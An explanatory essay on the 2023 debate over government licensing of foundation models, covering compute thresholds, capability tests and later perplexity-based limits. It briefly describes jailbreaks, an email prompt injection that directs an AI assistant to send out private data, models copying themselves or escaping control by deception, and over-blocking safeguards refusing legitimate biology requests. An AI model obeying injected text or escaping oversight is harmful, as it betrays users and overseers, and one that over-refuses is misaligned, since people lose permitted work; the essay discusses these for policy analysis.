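# The 2023 academic case that licensing foundation models would not work

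## The 2023 licensing proposals and the researchers who opposed them

In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, several US senators and a group of governance researchers proposed requiring developers to get a government license before training or releasing the most capable AI models. The United States already licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, but no federal agency was responsible for approving general-purpose AI models. Other researchers, most of them at Princeton and Stanford, replied that the government could not run or enforce such a system, and that licensing was poorly suited to the harms people feared.

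The dispute concerned foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. GPT-4, for example, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can write computer code, summarize a contract and answer a medical question. Frontier models are the foundation models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### License, registration, disclosure and audit

A license is permission to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that licensing differs from lighter rules because officials review and deliberate before they grant a license. For example, a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, manufacturing details and a draft label, then wait for the agency's decision.

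Registration requires much less than licensing. A developer gives the government information about a model without having to wait for approval, though it may face a penalty for failing to file. People who agree to act for a foreign government in the United States, for example, must register with the Justice Department within ten days of the agreement. Guha and colleagues compare registration to checking a box. It is meant to tell officials what exists so they can respond when something goes wrong.

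The same researchers define two more tools in a shorter policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). Disclosure requires a developer to publish information, for example about a model's training data or performance. In an audit, an auditor checks whether a system complies with a law or standard, either before or after its release.

Official labels do not always follow these definitions. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one, so its registration is in effect a license. A disclosure duty that only a few rich firms could afford to meet would also work much like a license. Some of the 2023 plans combined these tools by making registration or audits part of the licensing system. For AI, a government could require a development license before a developer trains a model and a deployment license before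 the developer releases it.

### OpenAI and Microsoft, May 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to Congress on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He then asked for safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted independent experts to audit compliance. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency could be American or global.

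Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models would need a license. Altman answered that the easiest method would be to require one above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). He was not sure that this was the best method, and he expected the threshold to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to draw the line by what a model can do, which he thought more accurate but harder. Asked for examples, he offered a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and a model that can help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects working below the line would not need a license.

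Altman did not want licenses for the models of the day. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme would matter as the field approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that this might take a long time. (His Senate testimony two years later had a very different emphasis, as Fortune (2025) reported.)

Senators and witnesses were divided on the idea. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission, and called a license the simplest solution. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing authorities rather than a new agency. When Graham pressed her, she said only that some tools might need a license.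 Hirono said she could not yet picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a versatile technology.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, followed on 25 May with a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023), published under the name of its president, Brad Smith. The company wanted a new agency and licenses for highly capable foundation models. It also wanted licenses for the data centers that train and run them, as Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported, and "know your customer" rules like those banks follow to prevent fraud. The data-center license would extend the duty from a model's developer to the firm that supplies the computing power, often a different company.

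### The July 2023 paper and its case for acting before release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest argument in July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, a law firm and AI companies. Four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They chose "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

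Most existing and proposed AI rules at the time covered specific uses of AI, such as policing or controlling infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but would probably miss some of the most serious risks, and they gave three reasons.

One reason is that capabilities appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and compute, but particular skills can arrive suddenly, and the paper's examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Users also find abilities after release. They discovered, for instance, that a language model solves problems better when asked to reason step by step. A released model can also gain abilities when someone connects it to a search engine or trains it on specialist data. A regulator that watches only hospitals and power plants may therefore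 miss a dangerous ability that appears elsewhere. This evidence supports unpredictability more than danger. All the sudden skills in the examples are harmless, researchers disputed whether the jumps were real, and the authors wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities.

Misuse is also hard to prevent once the public has access to a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions inside ordinary material. In the paper's example, an email that looks innocent to its recipient contains text directing an AI email assistant to send out the user's private data. Even a perfectly obedient model could still be misused, because the same skill at writing persuasive copy is useful to both a company's marketing staff and a propagandist,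 and the developer often cannot tell which of them is asking.

The remaining reason is that models spread. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. A model can leave its developer's control through open release, theft or imitation. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights (learned parameters) of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA, though later work found that such imitations fall short of the original. The authors caution that these cases may not be typical.

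If a developer may not know what its model can do, cannot reliably stop people from misusing it and cannot recall it once copies circulate, then the most dependable time to act is before release, because a rule that starts at the point of use comes too late. Critics of licensing accepted much of the third premise but concluded from it that nobody could contain the models at all.

In their paper, Anderljung and colleagues were much more hesitant about licensing than about the need for some kind of regulation. They first asked for safety standards and for ways to keep regulators informed, including registration and reporting. They discussed licensing later, as one possible way to make developers comply, after voluntary certification and an authority with powers to investigate and fine. They considered it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale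 harm and other approaches look inadequate. They wrote that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Where licensing was justified, a developer would obtain a deployment license by showing that it had met a set of safety standards, as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. The paper suggested a development license as a possible addition, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use a model internally before releasing it. To get one, a developer might have to protect the model against theft and assess its risks before training it. Requiring permission this early is rarer, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for test flights, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

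Anderljung and colleagues also warned that rules written too early might be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change. An agency without expertise might be swayed by the firms it regulates, and even a competent one might strengthen established companies. They suggested a very large amount of training compute, perhaps 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as a first way to identify frontier models, and admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law. The paper therefore already contained several of the objections that critics raised against licensing. Anderljung and colleagues treated them as problems to solve before licensing began, while the critics saw them as reasons to choose other tools.

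### Two plans from the Senate

On 27 July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would create a commission with an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. As Guha and colleagues describe the bill, a company offering a generative AI platform would need a license to operate once it passed set levels of monthly users and annual sales. Its top executives would have to certify every year that the company complied with rules on competition, privacy, disclosure and the reduction of harms such as discrimination and addictive design. The license requirement would depend on the size of the business and not on how dangerous its model is, so a small firm with a dangerous model would not need a license.

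The leaders of the Senate subcommittee that held the May hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, outlined a different law in September. Their framework would create an independent body to license companies that deploy "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or AI for high-risk situations. An applicant would have to register information about its models, test them before release, manage their risks and training data, report harmful incidents and submit to audits by the body. Smith endorsed the plan on 12 September in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

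In 2023, "licensing" referred to several different arrangements. Microsoft proposed requiring licenses for models and data centers. Warren and Graham proposed licensing companies based on their size, while Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing them based on the models they deploy. An objection to one proposal may not apply to another. For example, the weaknesses of compute thresholds do not count against the Warren-Graham bill, which bases its thresholds on users and sales.

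### The critics

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote first. Their essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, came out on 10 June 2023, before the July paper and both Senate plans, so they were responding to proposals that OpenAI and others had already made. They argue against non-proliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can build or hold the most capable models. They think governments could not enforce such a limit for long, and that trying to would leave the industry more concentrated.

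Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning to the public, replied directly to the July paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that controlling development would place dangerous power in a few hands and that governments should regulate uses instead. The essay appeared on 10 July 2023, although its web address contains the date 2023-11-07.

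The most detailed criticism came from Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence, Daniel Ho and eight others, nearly all of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford. They published a policy brief in November 2023 and the final article in *The George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. They assessed each regulatory tool for technical feasibility, meaning whether the methods needed to comply with a rule or check compliance exist, and for institutional feasibility, meaning whether a government has the staff, expertise and powers to run it. They did not consider whether Congress would pass such a law. They found serious difficulties with licensing, disclosure, registration and audits.

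The final article is imperfect evidence of what critics knew in 2023, because its authors kept adding to it after that year. For example, it includes a count of the AI medical devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. It also loosely attributes the July paper's proposals to "OpenAI researchers", although only four of that paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

Some supporters and critics of licensing worked together. Anderljung and colleagues thank both Howard and Rishi Bommasani, one of the Stanford group, for comments on their paper. In the same month, Anderljung's co-author Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the Stanford article, joined the publisher Tim O'Reilly in proposing a national registry for large AI models. People who disagreed about licensing could still agree that the government should know which models exist.

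### What a licensing system has to settle

A licensing law must specify which models need a license, and Altman's two suggestions, a compute threshold and a list of dangerous capabilities, could cover different models. It must also set a test for applicants to pass. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. Someone has to judge the results, and in 2023 none of the proposed oversight bodies existed. The government also needs a way to find and stop developers who never apply.

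A threshold that covers only a few giant companies in one year may cover many small ones later, as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Lawmakers also have to decide which harms the license is meant to prevent. The July paper was about severe threats to public safety, while Warren and Graham were also concerned with competition, privacy and addictive design, and a test that works for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

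## Deciding which models need a license

If developers need a license before they train a model, lawmakers have to describe models that do not exist yet, and even the developers can only guess what those models will be able to do. Lawmakers therefore need a proxy for danger that officials can measure early. The candidates in 2023 included the compute threshold and the list of capabilities that Altman had suggested, the number of users, and the size of the company. Some later bills added the cost of training.

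Any stand-in for danger will sometimes cover a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one. How much it matters that a harmless model is covered depends on what the developer must then do. Filing a report takes a large developer little effort, so a government can set a low threshold for reporting even if it covers many harmless models. The same threshold would do far more damage if used for licensing, because a license requirement can delay a project for months or stop it.

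### How engineers estimate training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the usual kind of model, engineers estimate the compute of the main training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, engineers count only those parameters.

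In *Drawing Lines*, an essay on how governments should sort foundation models into tiers, Bommasani (2023) reports that Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as an initial threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the same formula. That is above the threshold European governments chose and below the American one.

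A developer picks both numbers before training starts, so it can do this calculation in advance. The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Leaving them out made little difference to the total in 2023, because those stages used little compute compared with the main run.

### Why critics distrusted compute

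Bommasani published his essay on 18 November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act and less than three weeks after President Biden had put a compute threshold into an executive order. He granted that compute has two advantages. Engineers know how to measure it, certainly better than most of the alternatives, and a developer can estimate it early enough to prepare for the duties that will follow.

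His main objection was that the public cares about what a model does, and compute only measures what went into training it. Research on "scaling laws" had shown that more compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting the next word, but nobody had shown that compute reliably predicts how a model will do on tests of risk or how much it will affect society. Compute also doesn't reflect how a model is distributed. Two models trained with the same amount of compute will have very different effects if one stays inside a laboratory and the other is free to download.

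Different kinds of models also need very different amounts of compute. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion cost much less to train than leading language models, yet Bommasani pointed to direct evidence that Stable Diffusion had contributed to AI-generated pornography. A compute threshold set for the largest language models would probably exclude every image generator, while one low enough to include Stable Diffusion would also cover many ordinary language models.

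Guha and colleagues made a similar point about chemical weapons. They cited an experiment in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. In less than six hours, on the researchers' own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. The model was small and was not a language model. Anderljung and colleagues knew of the experiment and had deliberately left such narrow models out of their definition because they thought more targeted laws suit them better. That choice is reasonable, but a license for large foundation models would then not cover this route to a chemical weapon, and its supporters should not count the whole risk among the harms it would prevent.

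Small models also catch up with large ones as better algorithms let developers get more from each operation. Bommasani named two techniques that add little to the compute total but had already changed models' behavior a great deal: asking a model to reason step by step, and training it on people's ratings of its answers. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that good data and new algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute, as the Chinese company DeepSeek later did.

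### Lists of capabilities and counts of users

A licensing law aimed at what models can do would naturally list the dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples: letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and escaping human control through deception. They said it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous." A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads gives a non-expert some help toward making a biological weapon, as a textbook does. To turn the list into a legal test, officials would need to agree on how much help is too much and how to measure it.

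In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure a model's capabilities. Although Bommasani had helped design HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models, he judged such evaluations too immature for deciding which models deserved more scrutiny. A list of capabilities is also a poor trigger for a development license, because nobody can test a model before it is built.

The number of users is much easier to establish, and the Warren-Graham bill relied partly on it. But a license requirement that began at tens of millions of users would not have applied to OpenAI while it was training GPT-4, the most capable language model of its day. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and until ChatGPT came out at the end of November, OpenAI's language models reached the public mainly through products that other companies had built on them. ChatGPT then gained a million users in five days, which would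 have given a licensing office very little warning.

Bommasani rejected developer size as a criterion for the same reason. Startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built some of the most influential models but would have ranked low on a measure such as number of employees. A size criterion could also cover a very large company that was building a model for its own narrow purpose. These objections apply to licensing for public safety, but the number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with a company's reach, such as addictive design.

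### Bommasani's alternative: count what people build on a model

Bommasani wanted governments to give more scrutiny to the models with the greatest effect on society. He took the idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which places its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since most people do not use a foundation model directly, he suggested that officials could count the applications that depend on a model, or add up the users of those applications. For example, the language-learning app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley had both built on GPT-4.

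No government had a system for collecting this information, but the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act offered a way to start. It would have required companies to register both foundation models and "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in sensitive fields, in a public database. Bommasani suggested also requiring the maker of each high-risk system to name the foundation models it uses. Officials could then rank models by how many high-risk systems used them, or by how many kinds of high-risk systems did. The method would also work for open-weight models, whose developers usually cannot see who is running them.

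Bommasani acknowledged that counting a model's registered high-risk applications would ignore every application outside the high-risk categories and treat very different uses as equal. The count also takes time, because a model has to be on the market before anyone can build on it. That delay defeats the purpose of a law meant to catch dangerous abilities before release. A model stolen from the developer's servers, or used by one skilled attacker for a single attack, may have no registered applications. The measure suits harms that grow with ordinary use, such as bias in hiring software, but is nearly useless for the sudden, severe harms that the licensing paper was about.

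He saw promise in mixing several measures rather than leaving developers alone. In December, his research center followed up with a two-tier proposal for the AI Act, calling it "myopic" to place every duty on the companies that build applications (Stanford CRFM, 2023). All foundation model developers would disclose basic information, at little cost, and developers of high-impact models would have further duties.

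### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds could fairly reply to much of this criticism that they had never meant compute to measure danger. Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators should assume any model more advanced than the existing ones might be dangerous, and that compute roughly indicates which models those will be. Officials would then test these models and narrow or widen the definition as they learned which kinds of training produce dangerous abilities.

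A compute threshold used as a filter can be crude as long as it misses few dangerous models. A false alarm only leads to some extra testing, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold goes untested, and nobody discovers the mistake until something goes wrong. This defense of compute thresholds is much stronger when crossing the threshold only means that a developer must test its model and report the results, because compute is then just a filter. If crossing it triggers a development license, compute alone determines who must stop and wait, and testing comes too late to correct the threshold's errors.

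### The thresholds that governments adopted

Governments took up compute thresholds quickly, but attached them to lighter duties than a license.

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data | None | Developer reports to the federal government |
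| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | European Commission can also designate models below the line | Developer notifies the Commission and takes on extra safety duties |
| California, 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developer publishes safety information and reports incidents |
| New York, 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | In the bill as legislators first passed it, a training cost above $100 million | Similar to California |

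The American order set its general threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, well above the training compute of any model then in use. Bommasani cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first model that outside analysts placed clearly above the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month, so there was almost no chance to test whether the general threshold worked.

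The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "systemic risk" unless the developer can persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold after considering its performance, training data and reach, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. This combination of compute and other measures is close to what Bommasani had thought promising.

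California also used two measures, compute and revenue. The National Law Review explains that anyone who has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer", and that the most demanding duties fall only on those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test spares startups, but it brings back the problem that Bommasani saw in judging developers by their size. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's. By October 2026 Illinois had also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A bill in Michigan uses spending instead of compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover any developer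 that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Legislators can picture money more easily than FLOP, but a cost threshold covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. A government can also choose not to publish its threshold, as the White House did with the scope of its 2026 framework.

### Fine-tuned models

Many companies take an existing foundation model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on their own data. A licensing law has to specify whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it.

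In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the modified version, as its provider, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. By the same formula, fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, a large amount of text, would use 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup>, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold.

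The rule protects thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It also lets through the kind of change that worried people in 2023, since removing a model's safety training or teaching it a dangerous specialty can take very little compute. Anderljung and colleagues would have dealt with this by assessing the original foundation model, which they count as frontier AI if someone *could* fine-tune it into a severe danger in a single field. The developer who released the model would then have the burden of foreseeing what strangers will do with it.

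California counts the compute used in the original training run together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by moving compute from the main run to a later stage.

### How the lines have held up

The two thresholds had opposite problems. The European one soon covered many models. In late 2023 GPT-4 was the largest publicly known model, at about twice the European threshold. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models, from 12 developers, that it believed were above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Guha and colleagues had asked how AI rules could keep their scope from "ballooning", and the scope of the European threshold had grown many times over before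 the Act's duties for these models took effect. If crossing the threshold had triggered a license, officials would have had to handle all of those cases.

Important models fell below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, some of them with much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that, since the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones,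 Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

This is strong evidence for the critics. The threshold that licensing's supporters had suggested and California had enacted missed models at the front of the field only three years later. The threshold had already had a practical consequence. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's law had not applied to an incident involving OpenAI. McCandlish said that an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> line alone.

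Anthropic still recommends using compute thresholds. It called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Applying the lower threshold only to large developers would exempt small companies that can now afford a training run the size of GPT-4's. McCandlish added that rules should take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

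A threshold can keep up with the technology if someone is responsible for updating it. California's law tells the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year so that they continue to cover developers "at the frontier", in the department's words. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Any adjustment will therefore come well after the models that made it necessary.

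Nobody outside the companies can say how many models are above either line in December 2026. Most developers treat training compute as a trade secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a general statement would have some downside for Anthropic. Bommasani complained in 2023 that this secrecy "cripples" the design of tiers, because officials cannot check which companies a proposed line would cover. Without a duty to report compute, a regulator has to rely on outside estimates or on developers coming forward to know whom to regulate.

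### What reasoning models did to the measure

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Letting such a model run longer often improves its answers, so the same model can be noticeably more capable for a customer who pays for a longer run. A threshold based on training compute does not count the extra compute used to run the model.

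Developers also began to put more work into reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason well. Progress sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many ability tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years after the spring of 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this coincided with the rise of reasoning models but does not prove that they caused it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives more direct evidence by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

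California and the EU count reinforcement learning toward their compute totals, so their thresholds still partly track capability. The thresholds have become less accurate because a FLOP spent at one stage can now add far more capability than a FLOP spent at another, and the total weights both equally.

### Perplexity as a replacement, November and December 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist offered a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averages these logarithms over the whole text and reverses the sign:

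log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>n</sub>)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity "pretraining loss" because the first stage of training is meant to reduce it.

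Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

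Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly called for such limits on 30 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under such an agreement, companies would not need government permission, but, as with licensing, someone would have to decide which models exceed the limits.

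Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In Kaplan's view, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable, and it is easy to game. A limit based on loss would also give companies a reason to put still more effort into reinforcement learning.

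OpenAI's numbers support the first of these complaints. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. Nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have missed almost all of that progress. Mowshowitz also warned that different companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

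In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, described how a company might game a limit on pre-training perplexity. It could build a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test a probability of zero, which would make its score infinitely bad. An auditor would notice that trick, but finding subtler ones could require a close reading of the company's algorithms and training data. Larsen and colleagues also feared that companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods and save them, allowing a sudden jump once the limit was lifted or broken. They still supported the proposal because they thought even an imperfect limit would gain time and could be improved later. They also thought an outside body could assemble a shared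 test set fairly easily.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models of different ages but equal perplexity. Ivanov estimated that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov was unsure that closed models would, particularly if a cap left companies with no other way to improve them.

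## Setting the test a model must pass and finding an agency to run it

Once a law defines which models need a license, by compute or some other measure, an agency must decide which to approve. It needs a test that separates acceptable models from dangerous ones, and staff who can run the test or check the results. Guha and colleagues doubted that a government could develop the test or find the staff. A foundation model has no fixed task to test, officials would have to write the standards before anyone knew how people would use the model, and developers keep changing their models after release.

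### A test for a model with no fixed task

A safety test works best when it imitates how people use a product. Car crash tests, for example, copy common kinds of road collision. Even these tests can miss important risks. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that crash dummies built like men may help explain why men and women are not equally safe in real crashes.

A foundation model has no fixed use to test it for, because customers decide what to do with it after it is built. Researchers sometimes call these models "taskless" for that reason. Much AI research in 2023 consisted of finding out where such models worked well and where they failed, so an agency setting standards before release would have been writing them for uses that nobody had discovered.

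This objection is very strong against a license meant to certify that a model is trustworthy in general. Whether a model is accurate or fair enough depends on what it is for, and researchers define fairness in several conflicting ways. The objection is weaker against the license that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, which was meant to address a few severe dangers. An examiner does not need to foresee every use of a model to test whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

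Guha and colleagues noted that some companies were already moving in this direction. In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to release models that could be catastrophically misused, and compared its plan to the safety testing of cars and aircraft. The Stanford group thought such a promise could easily turn into a licensing system with audits. They also suggested that governments first try "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, so that companies and regulators could learn what a sensible standard would be.

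### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made the more basic objection that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model does not have. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks someone to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to give the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse legitimate emails too.

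They thought the same was true of biology, because most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work. They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Otherwise they wanted to put most defenses where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners do. They wrote that someone can always misuse a model, but they still saw a purpose for red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results out of a model, only as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

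On this view a pass-or-fail test is close to useless, since every capable model would fail it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that sometimes it makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. That seems right. The phishing example shows that a model often cannot tell a good request from a bad one, but models may still differ in how useful they are to an attacker, and a license could depend on that.

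Anthropic's recent releases show that much of a model's safety can lie outside the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The safeguards also produce the false alarms that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on an earlier version of Fable by about 85 percent, though it still barred work in virology and toxicology.

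An agency licensing Fable would therefore have to approve the model, its filters and the rules about who gets which version. With an open-weight model, the agency would have much less to approve, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. The model's own abilities matter most in that situation, so the case for testing the model alone is strongest.

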